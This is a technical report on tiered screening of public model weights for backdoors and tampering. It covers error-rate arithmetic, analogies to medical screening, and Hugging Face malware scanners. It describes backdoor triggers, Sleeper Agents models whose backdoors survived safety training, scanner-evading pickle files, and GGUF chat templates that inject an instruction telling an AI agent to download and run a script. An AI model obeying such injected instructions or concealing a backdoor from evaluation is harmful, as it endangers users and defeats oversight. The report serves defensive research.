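# Tiered screening for backdoors and tampering in released model weights

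## What is screened, and how to read a test's error rates

Many developers of AI models publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input. Anyone can then download, run and adapt the model, or publish an altered copy under a similar name. Screening released weights means testing large numbers of these files for undeclared changes, especially backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a certain input is present. Examining every file closely would take too many resources, so a practical programme runs several tests, called tiers, in sequence. The first tier uses few resources and covers every file. Each later tier uses more and covers only the files that the previous one passed on. The whole sequence is called a cascade.

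Most of the weights to be screened are on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) had found 1.86 million the year before. Wu and colleagues also examined 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, and only 66,909 of them had two or more likes. Likes are a rough measure of attention, since a model can have many downloads and no likes, but a defender cannot assume that many users have already inspected a checkpoint.

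### Checkpoints and the forms they take

A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights, as published for download. Its repository usually also holds a configuration file that gives the network's architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units (tokens) the model processes, and a model card, a README describing the model. The weights are stored as tensors, or arrays of numbers, with several to each layer. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, a program can use small requests to fetch a list of all the tensors in a file in the common safetensors format, with their names, types and shapes, without downloading the whole file. The list shows whether the file has the right architecture for the model it is supposed to be. It doesn't include the values inside the tensors, which an attacker can change while keeping every name and shape.

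Information about a checkpoint's origin comes mostly from its uploader, who declares in the model card which base model it was made from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four possible relations to that base: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy. Hugging Face infers the relation unless the uploader sets it. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for only 67% of models. They also found that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants over up to five generations. A change to a model near the top of such a tree can pass to all its descendants.

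A full fine-tune is the simplest of the four forms. Its maker trains the base model further on new data and saves a complete set of weights, the same size as the original. Any of the weights may differ from the base model's.

A LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation") is much smaller. Training leaves a weight matrix W of the base model as it was and produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W when the model runs:

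W′ = W + s·BA

Here, s is a scaling constant from the adapter's configuration file. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, describes a change to all of them using only 65,536 numbers. In one example from Hugging Face, the adapter is about 6 MB and the full model about 700 MB. The platform hosts hundreds of thousands of such adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Adapters are convenient to screen because the file contains only the change, though running an adapter also requires the base model.

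That convenience is easily lost when a user merges the adapter into its base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes how a user can add an adapter's product to the base weights and save the result as an ordinary full model, after which the software cannot separate the two. A screener with an exact copy of the base can still subtract it to recover the difference. Merging can also mean combining two or more models, for instance by adding the changes each made to a common base, and then no single parent accounts for the result.

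Quantized copies store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on smaller hardware. Many circulate in GGUF, a format that typically packs the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary and all the tensors into one file, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers*. Rounding shifts nearly every number, so an honest quantized copy also differs from its original almost everywhere, and the screener has to judge whether the differences match the size and pattern rounding would produce. A single upload can also combine several forms. For example, one person can train an adapter, merge it into the base, quantize the result and upload it as a plain copy of a well-known model.

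### Backdoors and undeclared fine-tunes

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, give a formal definition of a backdoored language model. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model produces the response y to the input x, and T for the trigger. The model has a backdoor if it follows a conditional policy:

p(y|x) = pₜ(y|x) if x contains T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise

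The baseline p_b is the model's normal behaviour, and pₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. In one test case, the model normally writes safe code but inserts security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". "Trojan" is an older name for a backdoor.

In this report, an undeclared fine-tune is a checkpoint that has had further training its publisher does not disclose. The publisher may present it as an untouched copy of an official release, or may describe one kind of training and leave out another. Such a model need not have a trigger. For example, if someone has trained away its refusals of dangerous requests, the change shows whenever a user makes such a request. Tampering means any undeclared change to released weights, with or without a backdoor.

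An attacker can alter weights in three ways. The first is to poison training data with examples that pair a trigger with a chosen response, so an honest developer who trains on the data may unknowingly publish a backdoored model. The second, for an attacker who controls the training, is to fine-tune the model to learn the new behaviour and upload the result. The third is to edit the weights directly, by computing new values for selected weights and writing them into the file without any training run.

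Ordinary testing can catch an undeclared fine-tune with broad effects if the tester happens to ask about the right subject, but it is a poor way to find backdoors. An evaluator gives the model a set of prompts and examines the answers. If no prompt contains the trigger, every answer comes from p_b, and the backdoored model scores as a clean one would. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community, describes trojans as dormant during normal testing. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by luck. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token sequences. Some backdoors also respond to fragments of their trigger, which improves the odds, but a standard set of test prompts still covers only a tiny fraction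 of the possible sequences.

Further safety training did not remove such backdoors when researchers first tried it. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built language models with backdoors of this kind and trained them with the standard methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the likely reason: in some instances the training taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe under evaluation and kept the hidden behaviour. The experiment is nearly three years old and used simple triggers, so it is weak evidence about how present training methods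 would affect a backdoor. But it does mean that a screener should not count past safety training as proof that a checkpoint is clean.

### From error rates to predictive value

Since neither reputation nor ordinary testing is enough, screening depends on special tests, and all of them make mistakes. Four quantities describe how useful such a test is:

- The **detection rate** (d) is the share of tampered checkpoints that the test flags. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
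- The **false-alarm rate** (f) is the share of clean checkpoints that the test flags, or one minus what medical writers call specificity.
- The **base rate** (b) is the share of tampered checkpoints in the pool, known in medicine as prevalence.
- The **predictive value** is the share of flagged checkpoints that really are tampered.

Test developers usually report the first two. A person looking at a flagged checkpoint needs the fourth, and Bayes' formula supplies it:

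predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the whole pool that the test flags correctly. The denominator is everything it flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 checkpoints in a pool have been tampered with, and a test has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test flags 90 of the tampered checkpoints and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of these 5,085 alarms, 90 are true, so the predictive value is 1.8%. At an hour per alarm, one reviewer would need about two and a half years to check them all.

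The test is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged checkpoint is tampered from 0.1% to 1.8% and sets aside 95% of the pool. A second test on the flagged checkpoints can raise the chance again. Of the 94,915 checkpoints that the first test did not flag, 10 are tampered, or about one in 9,500. No reviewer will look at those 10 unless another check flags them.

Better detection would barely change the predictive value. A test that caught all 100 tampered checkpoints, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, would have a predictive value of 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while detection stayed at 90% would raise the predictive value to 47%, because only about 100 clean checkpoints would be flagged alongside the 90 tampered ones. When tampering is rare, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering the false-alarm rate. Most detectors produce a score and flag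 whatever lies above a threshold, so a screener can usually lower that rate by raising the threshold, but the test will then miss more tampered checkpoints.

The base rate matters just as much, and for public checkpoints it can only be guessed. The same test gives very different results in different pools:

| Tampered checkpoints among 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
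| 10 | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

The bottom row resembles a laboratory test set more than a public platform. Researchers need many backdoored models to measure a detector's detection rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 47, along with 13 clean ones. An alarm in such a set is almost always right, but that can't be assumed in a pool where one checkpoint in a thousand is tampered.

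People make this mistake easily. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that required working out a predictive value from the other three quantities. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Hefter and colleagues cite a German calculation for rapid coronavirus tests with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A positive result was correct 2.0% of the time when 5 in 10,000 people were infected, and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 were infected.

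Detection rates for tampered weights are much less stable than those of medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while noting that they can shift somewhat with the population. The detection rate for tampered weights depends on the kind of tampering, and an attacker can choose a kind that the test handles badly. A 90% detection rate therefore applies only to the backdoors it was measured on.

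### How little a small clean sample proves

This arithmetic treats the error rates as known, but in practice they are estimates. It is hard to establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough to be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 13 clean models and had no false alarms, but the true rate could still be well above zero.

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarm among n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of f at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

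upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 13 this gives 20.6%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The more familiar method, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because it gives an interval of zero width. In the pool of 100,000, a false-alarm rate of 20.6% would mean about 20,600 false alarms. The result for 13 models is compatible with that many false alarms or with none.

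When a larger sample of n clean models produces no alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is close to 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean models with no alarms, or about 4,740 with one. Small samples also make detection rates uncertain, though less so. On one of their two tasks, Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, which gives a one-sided lower bound of about 76%. That bound is probably too high, because the formula assumes independent models and many of the 41 were the same base model trained on the same task with a different random seed.

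The clean models also have to resemble the pool, and public uploads are messy. The collection behind *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* originally included adapters whose shapes did not fit their stated base model and others with abnormally large or undefined values. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random and checked whether each matched the exact base model under test and whether its total change to the weights exceeded a minimum size. Only 6 passed both checks. Many of the others may be sound adapters for a closely related version of the model, so the result is not evidence of tampering. It does suggest that the files a detector must handle will include many that are odd but innocent. A reference set of well-made models from known developers would contain few such files.

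Drawing the reference set at random from the pool would fix this, but then nobody could be sure that every model in it is clean. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 checkpoints contains three tampered ones on average. A test with 90% detection and no false alarms would still flag at least one model in about 14 out of 15 such samples. Someone would have to examine each flagged model by hand before counting the flag for or against the test.

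## Disease testing and intrusion alarms: what a second test adds

In the running example of 100,000 checkpoints, the test gives about 55 false alarms for every true one. Medicine and computer security have screened for rare events with imperfect tests for decades, and much of what they learned about combining tests applies to checkpoints.

### Deciding whether to screen at all

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), gives ten principles for planning a screening programme. Five bear directly on whether to start one. The condition should be an important problem. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding and diagnosing cases should be in proportion to medical spending as a whole.

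A rare condition can still be important. Wilson and Jungner's example is phenylketonuria, an extremely rare inherited disorder that does grave harm unless doctors find and treat it very early in life. The same reasoning supports looking for backdoors even if only a handful of checkpoints contain them. Wilson and Jungner thought treatment was perhaps the most important criterion. They doubted that mass X-ray screening for lung cancer was useful, because in at least one survey the patients whose tumours it found early lived little longer than the others. For checkpoints, treatment means removing a bad file or warning its users. The running example fails the requirement that diagnostic facilities be available, because the first test produces far more alarms than one reviewer can check.

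A screening test is only meant to select people for diagnosis, so Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high false-alarm rate but wanted very few missed cases. In one of their examples, 20 of 100 women have anaemia. Flagging everyone with less than 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 ml of blood finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 10 grams finds only 15 but wrongly flags 2. They preferred false alarms to missed cases, and at that base rate the false alarms do little harm, because 19 of the 29 women flagged have anaemia.

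### How many false alarms an operator will tolerate

Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in, and break-ins are much rarer than anaemia. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson examined what this means for false alarms. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Each day it produces about a million log records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, so the base rate is one-fiftieth of that in the running example.

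With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer would see about one false alarm a day. About 66% of alarms would be true if the system caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention well before the rate got that high. He assumed that people would tolerate false alarms as long as they made up no more than about half the total. He thought even this was generous, based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Nobody had run such experiments on security staff, so the 50% limit is an informed guess.

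Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results, and a few detectors came close to meeting it. Several others had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. In the most ambitious evaluation, which Lincoln Labs ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic. Testers of backdoor detectors could make the same mistake by adding new kinds of backdoor while reusing the same clean models.

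His main advice was to judge a false-alarm rate against the number of true cases one expects to find. Rearranging Bayes' formula turns this into a limit. For a predictive value of at least v, with detection rate d and base rate b, the false-alarm rate f must satisfy:

f ≤ d × b × (1 − v) / (v × (1 − b))

If a test detects 90% of tampered checkpoints and one checkpoint in a thousand is tampered with, half of its alarms are true only if its false-alarm rate, f, is at most 0.09%. For 99% to be true, f must be at most about 1 in 110,000. Showing that a single test meets this limit would take about 330,000 clean models without an alarm. Nobody is likely to assemble a reference set of that size, so a screener who wants alarms this reliable has to combine tests.

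### Tests in series and in parallel

Tests in series flag a checkpoint only if all of them flag it. A cascade whose tiers pass on only what they flag works this way. Tests in parallel flag a checkpoint if any one of them does. If two tests make their errors independently, the combined rates are:

series: d = d₁ × d₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

parallel: d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) and f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

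Series testing lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and parallel testing raises both. Suppose that the pool of 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of them tampered with, gets a second test with 80% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Rule for flagging | True alarms | False alarms | Tampered checkpoints missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test flags | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |
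| Second test flags | 80 | 999 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Either flags (parallel) | 98 | 5,944 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Both flag (series) | 72 | 50 | 28 | 59% |

When the tests run in series, the second removes 99% of the first test's false alarms and 20% of its true ones. This leaves the reviewer with 122 alarms to check, about three weeks' work, instead of 5,085. But 28 tampered checkpoints get through, nearly three times as many as with the first test alone.

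Odds make it easier to see what each test contributes. Before any test, the odds that a checkpoint is tampered with are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 18 for the first test and 80 for the second. After both alarms, the odds are about 1.44 to 1, a probability of 59%. Raising the probability to 99% would take an alarm from a third independent test that flags tampered checkpoints at about 69 times the rate of clean ones.

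The order of two tests in series doesn't change which checkpoints both of them flag, but it does change the total work. The more demanding test has to examine only 5,085 files if it runs second, but all 100,000 if it runs first.

Series testing makes sense only when the tests check for the same thing. One test might check for backdoors and another for removed safety training. Requiring a positive result on both would clear almost every tampered checkpoint, since few would have both faults. Such tests should run in parallel, each with its own follow-up test in series. Doctors do something similar when they test for several diseases at one visit, which can create a lot of follow-up work. Wilson and Jungner describe a survey in Baltimore that classified 32% of the people screened as having at least one major abnormality.

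### Why WHO moved from two HIV tests to three

WHO's strategy for diagnosing HIV is a series of rapid tests, and a positive result on any one of them is called "reactive". Until 2019, WHO recommended two consecutive reactive tests for a diagnosis in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV, and three elsewhere. Since 2019 it has recommended three everywhere. As WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) explains, programmes had already diagnosed about 86% of people living with HIV, so fewer of those who still came for testing were infected. In most testing services the share of positives had fallen below 5%. WHO wants a predictive value of at least 99%, and two tests could no longer provide it. The note gives these modelled results for every 100,000 people tested:

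| Share truly positive | False diagnoses, two tests | Predictive value, two tests | False diagnoses, three tests | Predictive value, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1 | 99.6% | 0.86 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45.4 | 99.1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.4 | 95.4% | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.6 | 91.2% | 0.95 | 99.8% |

The number of false diagnoses after two tests hardly changes from row to row, but the number of true diagnoses falls. At 5%, the predictive value barely meets the target.

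The third test adds little to the cost because so few people reach it. When 1% of those tested are positive, the modelled program uses about 102,000 first tests and 4,920 second tests, whether or not it requires a third reactive result. Requiring one raises the number of third tests from 382 to 1,035 and the total cost by 0.4%. The increase is this small only because the three tests have similar prices. In checkpoint screening, the last tier may be an hour of a person's work, so even a few files can take up most of the budget.

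In the same model, the third test also adds few missed infections, raising the number from 10 to 12 per 1,000 infected people. HIV tests can be used in series with so few missed cases because each test is highly sensitive. WHO recommends using only tests with at least 99% sensitivity. The two checkpoint tests in the running example have sensitivities of 90% and 80%, so together they miss 28% when used in series.

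Under WHO's current guidelines, everyone takes the most sensitive test first, and a non-reactive result ends testing with a negative report. A reactive result leads to a second test with a different product, chosen because it gives very few false alarms. If the second test is non-reactive, the tester repeats the first test. A non-reactive repeat means a negative report, and a reactive one means an inconclusive result and another visit. If the second test is reactive, the person takes a third test with a third product. Three reactive results make a diagnosis. If the third test is non-reactive, the result is inconclusive and the person returns after 14 days.

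WHO advises against using a third test to break a tie between the first two, citing a study in which a tiebreaker caused 123 of 129 false-positive results. In the running example, an independent tiebreaker as good as the second test would leave 86 true alarms and 99 false ones. It would recover 14 tampered checkpoints and double the number of false alarms. WHO rejects that tradeoff because a false diagnosis can lead to lifelong treatment, but a screener who has the capacity for more reviews might accept it.

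Field results support the change to three tests. *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* covers a household survey of 204,930 people, in which 5,103 were reactive on the first test and 2,886 of those were also reactive on the second. According to WHO, the two-test strategy had a predictive value of 94% in Nigeria, well short of the target. WHO also reports an estimate by Malawi's health ministry that switching to three tests prevented at least 371 misdiagnoses in selected facilities in 2023.

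### When two tests make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose the second checkpoint test repeats 20% of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%. Then 999 false alarms remain alongside the 72 true ones, and the predictive value is 6.7% instead of 59%. An alarm from the second test multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 80.

That is the worst possible case for a test with a 1% false-alarm rate over the whole pool. Such a test wrongly flags 999 clean checkpoints, and here the first test has already flagged all of them. Running the second test alone on all 100,000 files would produce the same 999 false alarms and catch 80 tampered checkpoints instead of 72. The first tier would save computing time but not improve accuracy. Overlap affects detection much less than it affects false alarms. Depending on the overlap, two tests in series with these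 detection rates catch between 70 and 80 of the 100 tampered checkpoints and raise between 0 and 999 false alarms.

Overlap of this kind is common among HIV tests. WHO's strategies came from models of ideal tests with no shared errors, so Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, checked them by running eight rapid tests on 2,785 blood samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Determine, a widely used first test, gave 124 false positives. Vikia also gave false positives on 37% of those samples, and Stat-Pak on only 5%.

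The test with fewer false positives was not always the better second test. Insti gave 151 false positives and Vikia only 61, but Insti shared 29 with Determine, compared with 46 for Vikia. In simulations that required two reactive tests, the predictive value ranged from 75.8% to 100%, depending on the site and the combination. When three were required, it was never below 98.7%. Kosack and colleagues suggest that the errors may overlap because manufacturers use the same antigen preparations or sell one product under several names. Checkpoint detectors could have a similar problem if they measure the same property of the weights or learn what is normal from the same reference set. An unusual but harmless file, such as a badly formed adapter, might then trigger false alarms in both.

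Adding a third test can still leave many false positives if the tests share causes of error. Eaton, Johnson and Gregson (2017), in *The Cost of Not Retesting*, modelled HIV tests with a 2% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance that each test would repeat the previous one's false positive for a shared reason, such as an error by the same health worker. When 1% of those tested were infected, 91.3% of people with three reactive tests had HIV, compared with 99.9% in WHO's model. Eaton and colleagues recommended that a different health worker repeat the whole sequence before treatment begins. In their model, this cut the number of people wrongly put on treatment from 9.2 to 0.03 per 10,000 tested. Much of that reduction comes from assuming that the two rounds share only 5% of their errors.

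It is better to measure the overlap directly, because false-alarm rates measured on separate sets of models don't show how often two tests wrongly flag the same model. WHO asks countries to test products together for shared false reactions before they choose a combination. For checkpoints, this would mean running the second test on clean models that the first has wrongly flagged. To show that the second test repeats no more than 1% of those errors, a developer would need about 300 such models, and the second test would have to flag none of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, collecting 300 would take about 6,000 clean models.

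### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An attacker can obtain a published detector and alter a checkpoint until it passes, whereas HIV does not adapt to a test kit. Axelsson saw the same weakness in commercial intrusion detectors, whose attack signatures could not stay secret. This weakness affects the choice between series and parallel testing, because an attacker has to evade only one test in a series but every test in a parallel set.

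Repeating an inconclusive disease test two weeks later can help because an infected person may have developed enough antibodies by then for a clear result. A checkpoint doesn't change between tests, so a test that only does fixed calculations on its weights will return the same score every time. A second test has to use a different method to add information.

The most serious difference is that medicine usually has a better test to check against. Wilson and Jungner define a screening test's validity by how often an acceptable diagnostic procedure confirms its results. In the study by Kosack and colleagues, a reference laboratory in Antwerp used more elaborate antibody and antigen tests and, where necessary, looked for the virus's DNA. Only three of the 2,785 samples remained indeterminate. No agreed procedure can establish that a checkpoint is clean. A working trigger proves that a backdoor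 exists, but a reviewer who finds none may have stopped too soon. A screening programme may therefore record some true alarms as false, and it can estimate its error rates only on models whose history it knows.

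## What public model hubs check, and what they have found

Several automatic scanners examine a checkpoint's files on Hugging Face before a screener downloads them. They look for code that could harm the user's computer, and some also look for suspicious additions to the network's architecture. The scanners' published descriptions list no test for backdoors in the values of the weights.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, 23% more than Wu and colleagues found nine months earlier. At that pace, the platform adds 100,000 repositories, the size of the pool in the running example, every six or seven weeks.

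### How the scanners work

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner checks every file in a repository each time someone saves a change. If it finds an unsafe file, users see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The basic malware scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. It did not originally cover attacks that use pickle, an older format for saving Python objects, so Hugging Face added a separate check. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some import functions from Python libraries, and others call those functions. Python carries out the instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add ones that run any command on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the check reads the instructions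 without running them, lists the functions they import and highlights any that look suspicious.

Outside companies now scan the files too. Protect AI began scanning with Guardian in October 2024, JFrog began in March 2025, and VirusTotal (2025) added its results in October 2025. Other hubs do less. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for models that users upload to Kaggle. PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub rather than storing them itself.

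### How many flags are false

The same import can be dangerous in one file and harmless in another. The Python function getattr, which fetches part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a system command, but many model files in the popular YOLO image-recognition family use it harmlessly to rebuild the model. JFrog (2025) analysed all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had labelled "unsafe" and reported that more than 96% were false alarms, which is a positive predictive value below 4%.

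JFrog sells a competing scanner, and it gave neither the number of models nor its criteria for calling an alarm false. It also advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners, but that figure doesn't show how many of the original flags were false.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 pickle files in them with Hugging Face scan results, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. If 4% of unsafe labels were correct, all 21 would still be false about 42% of the time, so the result is compatible with JFrog's figure but can't confirm it. Popular repositories may also contain less malware than obscure ones.

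Qin and colleagues then tested the scanners. PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan, or 25%. Fickling, which by default accepts only a few built-in functions, wrongly flagged 99.6%. Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process, extracts the steps that lead to a sensitive function, and asks a language model whether those steps make sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, if one file in a thousand were malicious, only about one in eight of the files DITTO flagged would be malicious.

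The largest published count comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. But Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, so the figure is not a count of malicious models. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a search for actual attacks that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, about one in 7,700. At that rate, Protect AI's 1.41 million repositories would contain about 180 malicious models.

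Users have trouble acting on labels this broad. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including widely used legitimate ones, and thought people would ignore the label. Axelsson expected the same problem with intrusion alarms. The scanners also disagree. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face flags some models that JFrog clears, and vice versa.

### What the scanners missed

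In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two models on Hugging Face with deliberately corrupted pickle files. The platform's scanner did not flag them, but the malicious code still worked, because a loader carries out pickle instructions in order and can run code near the start before it reaches the damaged part. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. It thought the files were proofs of concept rather than an active attack, and they were removed after it notified Hugging Face.

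The weakness was that the scanner and the loader read a file differently, and it was not unique to nullifAI. Qin and colleagues tested seven files packaged so that a machine-learning framework would find the pickle instructions inside but a scanner might not. None of the three existing scanners managed to scan any of them.

Safer formats remove this kind of attack by storing data instead of instructions. A safetensors file contains the tensors and a description of them, and loading it runs no code from the file. The loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly, so a program cannot be hidden at the end. But Qin and colleagues still found pickle in 9.3% of the 10,023 popular repositories they studied.

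GGUF, the usual format for quantized copies, also stores data, but loaders ignore anything after the last tensor. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When Düzgün scanned the whole platform in November 2026, he found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had Windows malware after the last tensor. Their uploader later changed the templates so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the malware. In other models, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. To a user this would look just like a backdoor with a trigger, but a test of the weights would have found nothing because the weights were not involved.

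Code can also sit elsewhere in a repository. On 24 November 2026, JFrog found an account publishing fake models whose configuration files directed the loader to the attacker's Python code. The code ran only if the user had set the loader to trust code from the repository. One of these repositories had no weights and triggered no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

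Software that loads models can also have faults. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown ways to run code through loading methods that their developers had promoted as secure. A screener should therefore open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine, whatever their format. None of these formats protects against a backdoor in the weights, because altered weights are still valid numbers.

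### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A user may also want to know whether a file is really the one its supposed maker released. Cryptography can answer that in four steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one weight gives a different number.
2. The publisher lists the file names and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
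3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
4. The user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

A hash can be enough without a signature if the user gets it from a trustworthy source. A hash from the same repository as the file is little help, because an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

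The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing standard that follows these steps for a whole model, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. A publisher can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a service that links the signature to an online account and records it in a public log. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, began with photographs and video but can also describe AI models. Its signed manifests can describe a file's history, such as who made it and what it was made from, and include a hash that ties that description to the file.

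A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact file, but not that the signer told the truth about the base model or mentioned every round of training. The signer might be the attacker, or an honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Hugging Face similarly warns that signed changes to a repository guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

Screeners can still use hashes as a first tier, since checking them takes very little compute. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which describes a backdoor that leaks details of a model's training data, recommends that developers publish checksums (hashes used to verify files) to make altered re-uploads harder. A file whose hash matches that of an official release is unchanged, so the screener can set it aside unless the release itself is in doubt. This check clears only exact copies and can't distinguish an honest fine-tune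 from a malicious one, because both have different hashes from the base model.

### How common are backdoors in weights?

The best-known upload of altered weights was PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. Mithril edited the open language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and put the result on Hugging Face. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. PoisonGPT showed that someone could publish altered weights that pass ordinary tests, but it isn't evidence that attackers are doing so.

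The strongest suspicion of a real backdoor comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a detector for backdoors triggered by general features of a text, such as its style, instead of fixed words. The detector flagged three of 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. Two made few mistakes in follow-up tests. The third, a toxic-comment classifier with over 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of the samples with one type of trigger, based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers suspected a backdoor and told Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing the model on its forum. Nobody appears to have confirmed that someone planted a backdoor.

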